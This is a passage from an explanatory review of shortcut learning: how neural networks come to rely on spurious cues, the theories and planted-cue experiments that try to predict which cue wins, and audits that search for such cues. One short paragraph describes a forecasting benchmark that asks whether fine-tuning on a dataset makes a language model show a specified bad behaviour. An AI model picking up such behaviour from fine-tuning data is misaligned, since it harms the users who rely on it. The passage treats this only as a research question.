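A network's earlier training can reverse which cue it relies on more. Lim and colleagues trained two versions of the same network on pictures of cats and dogs in which the animal's colour was a spurious cue. The version that started from random weights relied on colour. The other had already trained on ImageNet, which contains cats and dogs, and it relied more on the animals themselves. The availability measured from the kernel reversed as well, but someone who had only the dataset could not have foreseen the reversal. The network that ignored the horse tag had also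 trained on ImageNet, so this result supports the explanation that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave for it.

In another test, the availability measure was wrong. The researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. The labels given by the background had lower availability than the correct labels, yet the network's test answers ended up closer to the background labels. The researchers found that the network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, because most of them were. This additional shortcut made the correct labels look more available than the background labels. When the data contain several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns later.

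### A prediction about batch size

Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to make a prediction that is easier to test. They treat each training example as a player whose strategy is to push the network towards either the core feature or a shortcut, and the strategy that reduces the loss more gains players. Under the theory's assumptions, the network settles on the shortcut if every update is calculated from the whole dataset, and on the core feature if updates are calculated from small random batches.

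They tested this on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Accuracy on new examples from the same source was 97.10% after training on the whole dataset at once and 98.06% after training in batches of 128. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence because this test can't show how much each network relied on colour. Colour alone would score 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal besides colour. Plots of how each example pushed on the weights are more informative. In these plots, the examples were still grouped by colour after whole-dataset training, but by digit after training in batches.

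A conflict test on networks that differ only in batch size would show whether batch size affects which cue a network uses on this dataset. Small batches don't always remove shortcuts, though. Lim and colleagues also used batches of 128 on Waterbirds, and their network still made many mistakes when the background didn't match the bird.

### What a forecaster would have to supply

All of these theories take the cues as given, and each needs some further information about them.

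| Theory | What someone must supply | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias (Shah and colleagues) | The cues, and how complex a boundary each needs | The network uses the simplest cue |
| Starvation by frequency (*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*) | The cues, and how often each appears in a class | The network learns the rarer cue poorly |
| Starvation by strength (*Gradient Starvation*) | The features' strengths in the network, and how training couples them | The stronger feature suppresses the weaker |
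| Kernel (Lim and colleagues) | The label each cue would give every example, and the network's kernel | The network first learns the cue that best matches the large eigenvalues |
| Evolutionary game (Li and colleagues) | The core feature, the shortcut and the batch size | Whole-dataset training favours the shortcut |

Li and colleagues calculated that colour accounted for 25.43% of the variation among their coloured digits, and digit class for 16.61%. Their theory implies that a network will tend to learn the cue with the larger share first. The calculation requires no training, but someone has to think of colour as a possible cue and record it for every picture.

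For the hospital X-rays, the pneumonia rates already showed the hospital's predictivity, and researchers could have used a kernel to estimate its availability. A high estimate would have strengthened the case for predicting that a network would use the hospital as a cue.

Predicting that the network will use the metal token is harder. If the token and the scanner each identify the hospital perfectly, their labels match on every X-ray, so Lim and colleagues' measure gives them the same availability. To separate them, the forecaster would need X-rays in which they disagree, perhaps created by swapping the tokens.

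The kernel can help somewhat in finding candidate cues. Lim and colleagues made heatmaps for the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in a small convolutional network. The heatmaps highlighted the patch for digits with patches; the background for birds; and the edges of the face or the background, instead of the hair, for faces. Someone would still have to work out what the network could be using in those regions of the face images, which might be the person's sex, the shape of the face or the style of the photograph.

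## Experiments with planted cues

Theories of shortcut learning require the cues to be supplied, and in a planted-cue experiment the researchers supply them. They choose two or more cues, decide how reliably each one indicates the label, add the cues to a dataset and train a network on it. Then they run a conflict test to see which cue the network uses.

Researchers can also run a conflict test on a model whose training they didn't control. *CueClash* (2026) does this with leading models that take both images and text, using computer-generated scenes in which an object's position in the image can conflict with its position in 3D space. This kind of test can show that a model relies on a cue, but researchers have to vary the cue's predictivity and availability in training to find out how much each contributed.

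### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cue networks use when several predict the class equally well. Their pictures showed simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training pictures, each of the three classes had its own colour, its own size and so on.

The test pictures contained every combination of cues. A small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by its size, class 2 by its shape and class 3 by its colour. The researchers scored the same answers four times, each time using a different cue to define the correct class. A network that follows only colour scores 100% when colour defines the correct class and 33.3% when any other cue does.

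The researchers trained three different architectures: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20), and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how to combine them. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. ResNet-20 also relied a little on size, less on shape, and least on orientation. The researchers repeated the training ten times from different random starting points, and the order hardly changed. When they left colour out, the networks used size instead.

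The researchers' explanation is that networks prefer cues with short descriptions. They estimated each cue's description length from the smallest ResNet that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, from simplest to most complex. A random ranking of four cues would match only one time in 24, so the agreement is decent evidence. But the researchers used the estimates to explain preferences they had already observed, not to forecast them.

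Another of their experiments suggests why the random starting point mattered so little. They took networks that followed a particular cue, shifted the weights at random and trained them again. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had followed size, shape or orientation switched to colour more often as the shifts grew. Rules based on colour seem to take up much more of the space of possible weights than rules based on the other cues, so training usually ends at a colour rule wherever it starts.

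### Trading predictivity against availability

Outside the laboratory, cues rarely predict the label equally well, so Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied predictivity and availability separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each example started as two hidden numbers, a core cue and a shortcut cue. The sign of the core cue matched the label 90% of the time, while the sign of the shortcut cue matched it between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment.

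The researchers then converted the two numbers into an input of 100 numbers, which was all the model received. They had two ways to make a cue more or less available:

- **Amplification** multiplies the cue's contribution to the input, so that it produces larger differences between examples.
- **Nesting** passes the cue through layers of a random network first, so that the model has to undo the scrambling to recover it.

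Using the shortcut cue isn't always a mistake, because it carries some real information about the label. In one setting, the shortcut cue was right 85% of the time. From the numbers the researchers give, the best possible classifier there would still use it, with about two and a half times as much weight on the core cue. So they defined shortcut bias as

shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the best classifier's reliance on it.

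To measure reliance, they tested the model on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two cues, half of which put the cues in conflict. For a model that agrees with each cue at least half the time, reliance is twice the difference between the share of answers that match the shortcut cue and the share that match the core cue. Reliance is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut cue and −1 for one that follows only the core cue.

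For example, suppose a model's answers match the shortcut cue on 80% of the combinations and the core cue on 70%. Its reliance is 2 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.2. If the best classifier's answers match the shortcut cue on 65% and the core cue on 85%, its reliance is −0.4. The model's shortcut bias is then 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6.

When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut cue was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

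Linear models had little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. Using the neural tangent kernel and simplifying assumptions, the researchers also proved that a very wide nonlinear network with one hidden layer always favours the more available of two equally predictive cues, while a linear network favours neither.

This seems to contradict the two-weight model in the previous section, which was linear and still took 90% of its output from the larger cue. The difference is probably that its two cues never disagreed, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data equally well. Hermann and colleagues used cues that often disagreed, so one set of weights fits best, and a linear model can find it whatever units the cues are in.

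They also used pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and made a cue more available by making its object bigger. A ResNet-18 relied more on the bigger object's colour, sometimes even when that colour was the less reliable cue. This could help explain why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does.

Their tests on Waterbirds support that explanation. When they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour, networks became better at recognising birds on the wrong background. So someone who knew only that backgrounds are large could reasonably have predicted that networks would use this cue family.

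### Predicting a language model's choice

Availability is harder to judge for a model that has already had some training. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a specific task. Pretraining makes some features of a sentence easier to extract than others. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed predicting whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature from how extractable the feature is after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. They found that extractability predicts when fine-tuned models rely on spurious cues.

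Anyone with the pretrained model can measure extractability before fine-tuning by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. The measure is a description length, which is low if the probe learns to detect the feature from few examples. Researchers compare sentences that differ only in the feature being measured. For the spurious feature, they compare sentences that contain only that feature with sentences that contain neither it nor the feature that defines the task. For the feature that defines the task, they compare sentences that contain both features with sentences that contain only the spurious one.

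*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same method to models that learn from rewards instead of labels, and found a similar preference. Extractability varied widely. In one sentiment task, the spurious feature had a description length of 171 and the intended feature 907, so the spurious one was much easier to extract. In another, the spurious feature had a length of 897 and the intended feature 159.

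This is closer to real forecasting than the experiment with coloured shapes, because the measurement comes before the training whose result it is meant to predict. The forecaster still needs example sentences that contain one feature without the other.

### How much data, and in what order

The amount of training data can also change which cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as though it were looking for the shortest way to write down the labels. The total length, in bits, is

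cost of describing the rule + number of examples × cost per label given the rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe, and encoding each label with it takes another 0.5 bits. A rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits to describe but only 0.3 bits per label. For N examples, the totals are equal when 100 + 0.5N = 2,100 + 0.3N, which gives N = 10,000. The theory predicts that a network will use colour if it is trained on fewer than 10,000 examples and shape if it is trained on more.

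The researchers tested this on handwritten digits that also had a colour and a watermark made of a column of pixels. They estimated the two costs for each cue by training separate networks on data in which only that cue was informative. From these they calculated the dataset size at which a network should switch cues, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes to find where the switch occurred. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

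That is an impressive result for a theory of shortcuts, because the theory predicts a number as well as a ranking. However, the networks changed over gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Marty and colleagues also note that the theory assumes each rule uses a separate set of cues, whereas real tasks have many partly predictive cues that a network can mix.

More data didn't always help. In one set of experiments, it shifted the networks from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. In another, the watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many separate patterns to use them. Those networks relied mostly on the digit when the dataset was medium-sized and on the watermarks when it was large. So a forecaster who knows every cue but not the size of the dataset could still be wrong about which cue a network will use.

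In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how a network's later behavior depends on how well a cue predicts the label early in training. They first trained networks on photographs of ten kinds of object overlaid with a faint texture, and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then fine-tuned the networks on pictures in which texture was a strong cue. The table gives the results on conflict pictures.

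| Texture matched object in early training | Correct before fine-tuning | Followed texture before | Correct after one pass | Followed texture after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With ten classes, a texture that matches the label 10% of the time contains no information about it. Networks first trained on such textures mostly didn't rely on texture, but they weren't very good at recognising the objects. One pass through the fine-tuning data nearly eliminated the benefit. After 48 passes, all the networks' predictions matched the texture every time, regardless of their early training.

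Degrading the pictures didn't help when the texture still matched every time, so the unreliability of the cue protected the networks, not the poor quality of the pictures. For a forecaster, the data from the last stage of training can therefore matter more than everything before it.

Some models also relied on the same texture much less than others did. When it matched 75% of the time, the networks in the table followed it on 74.7% of conflict pictures. Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each of several fixed sets of image features, most of them from pretrained networks. These classifiers followed the texture on 29.3% of conflict pictures.

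In a separate experiment on textured digits, they gave two small networks a texture that perfectly predicted the label from the start. After one pass of fine-tuning, the convolutional network got 3.2% of conflict pictures right, and the one that used attention, the mechanism in transformers, got 48.0% right. So the agreement between architectures that Scimeca and colleagues found doesn't hold for every pair of cues.

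### The same training, repeated

All of these predictions assume that training the same kind of model on the same data gives roughly the same result each time. McCoy, Min and Linzen tested this assumption in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

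On the internal test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then ran conflict tests for three reading heuristics they expected such models to learn. One is to assume that a sentence follows from another that contains all its words. This heuristic gives the wrong answer for "the judge thanked the baker" and "the baker thanked the judge".

On conflict cases for this word-overlap heuristic, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the cases that swapped the subject and object, as in the judge and baker example, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Someone who knew the model, the dataset and the exact cue still couldn't have predicted how strongly a particular run would rely on the cue.

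Results for the other two heuristics were much more predictable. Under the first, a sentence follows from another if it appears inside it as an unbroken string of words, and accuracy on this heuristic's conflict cases ranged from 1% to 14%. The second is similar but applies to complete grammatical units, and accuracy there ranged from 3% to 24%. So all 100 models mostly gave the answers that these two heuristics predict. How much the random seed matters seems to depend on the cue.

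The differences on word overlap don't look like small random errors. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the models that handled these cases fairly well and the models that failed them lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of weights that all fit the training data well, and moving from one basin to another means passing through weights that fit it worse. The colour rules that Scimeca and colleagues studied seem to occupy most of the available weight space, which may be why all ten runs found them. BERT's training, by contrast, could apparently reach at least two kinds of solution easily.

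D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger version of BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Scores on conflict tests varied with the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning, as McCoy and colleagues had guessed.

They also measured a gender shortcut in two other tasks, judging how similar two sentences are and identifying whom a pronoun refers to. For each model, they calculated how closely its associations between gender and profession matched the real share of women in each job. Across models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in the similarity task and from 0.26 to 0.51 in the pronoun task. Accuracy on the ordinary test gave almost no indication of which models had the stronger gender shortcut.

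Image classifiers varied too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the internal test. These results are less informative about shortcuts, because a drop in accuracy on pixelated pictures doesn't identify a cue.

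Most of this evidence is from 2019 and 2020. Later experiments suggest that the random seed still matters, at least in small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the test questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other.

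| Models | Spread on the ordinary measure | Spread on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fine-tunings of BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 83.6% to 84.8% accuracy | 5% to 55% accuracy on word-overlap conflicts |
| 100 larger BERT models, sentence similarity (D'Amour and colleagues) | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 correlation with gender shares |
| 100 larger BERT models, pronouns (D'Amour and colleagues) | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | 0.26 to 0.51 correlation with gender shares |
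| 278 small transformers (Yang and Park) | Pretraining loss within 5% | 7% to 50% accuracy on mixed groups |

The experiment with cities is somewhat encouraging for forecasters, although it isn't a shortcut test, since a model can fail on mixed questions without following a spurious cue. Only 15 of the 278 models, about 5%, scored 30% or more on the mixed questions. When the researchers ranked the pretrained models with a simple probe before fine-tuning, the top tenth contained 7 of those 15, so about a quarter of the models in it did well. This fits what Lovering and colleagues found. Some of what looks like luck in fine-tuning is already present in the pretrained model, where forecasters can partly measure it.

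Nobody knows how much the largest current models would vary on a test like the one for BERT. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The study used three seeds, too few to reveal a range like the one McCoy and colleagues found with 100.

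### Cues that nobody planted

Researchers can miss cues even in a dataset they have arranged themselves. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, arranged so that recorded ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label perfectly in training. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these three cues together couldn't account for the networks' perfect scores on new pictures in which the cues still agreed. The researchers concluded that there was probably another cue they hadn't labelled. Their conflict test couldn't identify it, because a conflict test needs a label for every cue it compares.

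They also took the preference for ethnicity as a sign that networks tend to use skin colour. That is plausible because the networks strongly preferred colour in the simple shapes, but the ethnicity label correlates with many visible features besides skin colour, and the experiment didn't separate them.

The general findings about availability can also lead to conflicting predictions about a real dataset. The metal token on the hospital X-rays should be a simple cue, so the results on complexity suggest that a network would readily use it. But the token is also tiny, and the results on size suggest that a network would more readily use traces that cover the whole picture, such as those left by a scanner or by image processing. A forecaster would have no good way to decide which finding matters more without measuring both cues on that network and those X-rays.

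Researchers could take X-rays from a single hospital, add a token to some and a scanner-like trace to others, and vary how well each predicts pneumonia. If they trained enough copies of a network to see how much the result depends on the seed, they could predict fairly well which of the two cues a similar network would rely on more. But a network trained on the real X-rays might still use a cue that they hadn't planted.

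## Predictions made before the result was known

Researchers who plant the cues know in advance which ones to test. To foresee which cue a model will use, someone has to name it without being given a list and before the result is known. Fredkin's guess about the tanks would be an example if anyone had checked it. Only a few published cases come close, and the most famous of them tested an easier kind of prediction.

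### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the photos. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for showing which parts of an input mattered most to a single prediction, and they needed a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people notice that a classifier is bad. People often retell this as an accident, in which the researchers were surprised to find that a classifier that did well relied only on snow.

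They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing Google network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered again.

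| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The students were diagnosing a finished classifier from its answers, which is easier than predicting what a classifier will learn, so the result doesn't show that 44% of trained people can foresee a shortcut. The classifier's two mistakes were especially helpful to them. The husky in the snow was a conflict test, and the students could see that the classifier had relied on the background.

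Ribeiro and colleagues also scored the answers generously, counting any mention of snow, the background or something equivalent as correct, so some of the 12 may have mentioned the background without naming snow. All the students speculated about other patterns too, and the published results don't include a count of these wrong guesses.

Even with all this help, 15 of the 27 didn't mention the background, which suggests that the snow wasn't obvious.

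The same paper describes a spurious cue that nobody planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" scored 94% on an internal test, partly by using words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone could have found this by counting words, but Ribeiro and colleagues write that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for these messages that wouldn't work elsewhere. They also cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing the problem.

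### Three reading heuristics

The best example of a successful prediction is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) predicted that models trained to decide whether one sentence implies another would rely on three heuristics. The models would tend to answer "yes" if the second sentence used only words from the first, appeared in it as an unbroken string, or formed a complete grammatical unit within it. A model relying on unbroken strings would wrongly say that "the singer beside the plumber laughed" implies "the plumber laughed". One relying on grammatical units would wrongly say that "if the singer arrived, the plumber laughed" implies "the singer arrived". Later researchers tested the three heuristics on 100 copies of BERT.

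They gave two reasons for expecting models to learn these rules. One was that the rules usually work in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that researchers commonly use for training. The table shows how many training pairs each rule applies to. Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
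| Word overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Unbroken string | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model could handle many of the exceptions to word overlap with another shortcut, by treating a missing negation as a sign of contradiction. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care".

As with the pneumonia rates, someone could have made this calculation before training anything. But the reading heuristics were harder to spot. The word-overlap rule applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs (about 0.6%), so someone had to think of the rule before they could count the pairs.

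The other reason was how the models process sentences. A model that ignores word order seemed likely to use word overlap, one that processes words in sequence seemed likely to use unbroken strings of words, and one that uses a grammatical tree seemed likely to use grammatical units.

To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. All four models the team tested scored between 93% and 100% on the first half. The table shows the models' scores on the second half, where guessing would score 50%.

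| Model | How it reads | Ordinary MNLI test | Word overlap wrong | Unbroken string wrong | Grammatical unit wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | In sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | From a grammatical tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Pretrained transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% mean that the models mostly gave the answers the heuristics predict. If they had just answered "yes" to everything, they would have done much worse on the ordinary test. Three linguistically trained people averaged 97% on a sample of the sentences, so the task wasn't impossible. Paid online workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no".

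When the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's scores rose to about 100% on every part of the test. So BERT could learn to classify these pairs correctly, but the original training data wasn't enough to teach it to. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the templates that the researchers used to generate the sentences. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT improved on some of the omitted templates but not on others.

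The prediction about how the models process sentences was less successful. All four models failed on all three heuristics. The tree-based model seemed the most likely to use the heuristic based on grammatical units, but it relied on it less than the two simpler models did. McCoy and colleagues point out that the heuristics overlap, so a model that uses the broadest one will also fail the tests for the others.

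This still seems to be a real case of foreseeing which cue a model will use, though the researchers had some help. Others had found evidence in 2018 that models use word overlap, and two of the three researchers had run a pilot study on one type of unbroken string. The paper has no dated record of the predictions, so readers can't tell whether the researchers considered other heuristics and dropped them. The result for word overlap came from a single run of BERT. Scores on that heuristic varied widely in the later experiment with 100 runs, so a different run could have made the prediction look wrong.

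#### Newer models

Testing models for these heuristics is still standard. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested large language models on 3,000 HANS examples for each heuristic, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) revisited HANS and similar datasets.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used a different test. It removed all the nouns from MNLI's sentence pairs and measured how much of their above-chance performance models kept. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was trained on MNLI and kept 72%. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. A model that needs the whole sentence should do much worse without the nouns, so the newer models seem to depend less on clues in the remaining words. But those words are sometimes enough to justify the answer, and the test doesn't show whether these models still follow the three heuristics.

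Language models can now propose heuristics too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model a sample of training sentences without their labels and asked for surface patterns that the task didn't logically require. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label, then rewrote sentences to remove each pattern and checked whether trained models changed their answers. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they kept for MNLI, including word overlap and negation. RoBERTa relied on only six, although it was trained on the same data.

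The ten guesses had already passed a statistical filter, so nine out of ten isn't the success rate for all the guesses. The language model may also have learned about word overlap and negation from published papers about MNLI. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried the same method on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, the classifiers relied on none of the patterns the method found.

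### Shape or texture

Experts have also been confident, and possibly wrong, about which cue a classifier uses. Before 2018, many researchers thought that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) quotes several of them, including the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". These statements described existing networks, but they imply a prediction that a network will follow shape if shape and texture conflict.

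Some earlier results had suggested that networks relied more on texture than on shape. Networks could still recognise pictures after researchers had destroyed the overall shapes but kept the textures, and they were bad at recognising sketches.

Geirhos and colleagues ran the conflict test with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Those of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, matched the texture 77.9% of the time, and for three other networks the figure ranged from 57.1% to 82.8%.

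The reliance on texture came largely from the training data. The researchers repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. So someone who knew only the architecture couldn't have predicted which cue the network would use.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result. They have three objections to the conflict test:

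1. The "texture" also contained colours and small pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.
2. It covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that the network relied mostly on local shape.

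That conclusion has its own weakness, because the edits weren't equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Some of the remaining "texture" may have been edges, which affect the same measures, but part of the difference between 80% and 28% could arise because the smoothing was gentler. Shuffling also creates sharp boundaries between the pieces, and a network may do badly just because it has never seen pictures like that.

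Both sets of results can be correct, because a network may classify images well without much texture when the shape is intact and still follow texture when the two conflict. The researchers also define shape and texture differently. The 2018 textures included some of what Burgert and colleagues count as local shape.

A 2015 forecast that "image networks will use shape" would therefore be hard to grade even now. Anyone can test these public networks, but researchers still disagree about which type of cue matters most. The answer also varies by field. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

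Texture isn't clearly a spurious cue either, since an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. The dispute is therefore better evidence about how well experts can predict a network's cues in general than about shortcuts.

### Recorded forecasts

There doesn't seem to be any published study in which people recorded, before a classifier was trained, which shortcut they expected it to learn. Researchers have recorded predictions about related questions, and these give some idea of how hard the task might be.

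In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) predicted whether small language models would keep a grammatical rule or fall back on a simpler pattern. One rule was to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", since Sue is a girl's name. The competing pattern was to say "he", the more common pronoun in the training text. A model trained on ordinary web text learned the rule early and got 94% of the test cases right, but later in the same training run it switched to "he" and scored close to zero.

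They committed their predictions to a public record before looking at the results. Of the 42 predictions, 22 were right, 12 were wrong and 8 couldn't be scored, so about 65% of the scoreable ones were right. Their success depended heavily on the question:

- All four predictions about the main comparison were right. These included which rules would survive on which kinds of text.
- All three scoreable predictions were right about what would happen to the pronoun rule when they edited the training text to contradict it.
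- Three of the six scoreable predictions about restoring the lost rule were wrong. Even large amounts of added evidence didn't reliably bring it back.
- Both predictions from a theory of how much evidence a rule needs to survive were wrong.

The 65% figure isn't a general estimate of how often experts are right about cues, because these predictions aren't independent and some were very exact (one failed by only 0.008). But Li and Sreedhar already knew both competing cues and could count how often the training text supported each. Someone predicting a shortcut in a new dataset would usually know much less.

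*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a format closer to predicting a shortcut from a dataset. It describes a 1,000-example training set and a specific bad behaviour to a forecaster, and asks for the probability that a language model will show this behaviour after fine-tuning on the data. The behaviour counts only if it increases by more than it would after harmless fine-tuning. The forecaster is told which behaviour to consider, much as a sceptic might be asked for the chance that a mushroom classifier uses baskets. A test of foresight in particular would require the forecaster to suggest the behaviour.

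Language models can also predict the results of machine-learning experiments to some extent. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had AI models propose changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and detecting toxic comments. Five leading models then predicted how each change would affect the program's score. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, the researchers had 269 changes to compare.

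The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, so its predictions captured about half of the variation in the outcomes. It correctly predicted whether the score would improve or get worse for 82% of the ideas. It was much better on some tasks than on others, with an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. All five models tended to underestimate large changes.

This experiment tested predictions of scores, not cues, and skill at predicting scores may not carry over to predicting cues. A forecaster could predict the hospital X-ray network's score almost perfectly without suspecting that the network used the hospital as a cue.

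People may know which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts and language models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. Both also rated how well each result could be predicted without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

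If experts can tell which of their guesses about shortcuts are likely to be right, their forecasts could be useful even with a low overall success rate. A radiologist's confident predictions, such as that a classifier will use chest drains, might usually be right, even if their vague suspicions about other features of the X-rays are not. To test this, researchers would have to record each guess and the expert's confidence in it before training begins.

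## Audits that look for the cue

An audit searches for spurious cues in either the dataset before training or the classifier afterwards. It is more systematic than a prediction from an expert's experience, which can only include cues that come to mind. However, each audit can find only certain types of cue. If audits could find every cue, nobody would need to foresee a particular one, because knowing that classifiers tend to use spurious cues would be reason enough to run an audit.

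### Searching a dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit called G-AUDIT. It uses the attributes that a dataset's creators recorded for each example, such as the patient's age or the year the picture was taken. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and a network can detect it in the input, so G-AUDIT measures both.

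Utility is how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about the label, and H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know the attribute. For the hospital X-rays, the pneumonia rates at NIH and Mount Sinai give an H(Y) of about 0.477 bits, and knowing the hospital reduces this to 0.322. The hospital's utility is the difference, 0.155 bits, or about a third of the original uncertainty.

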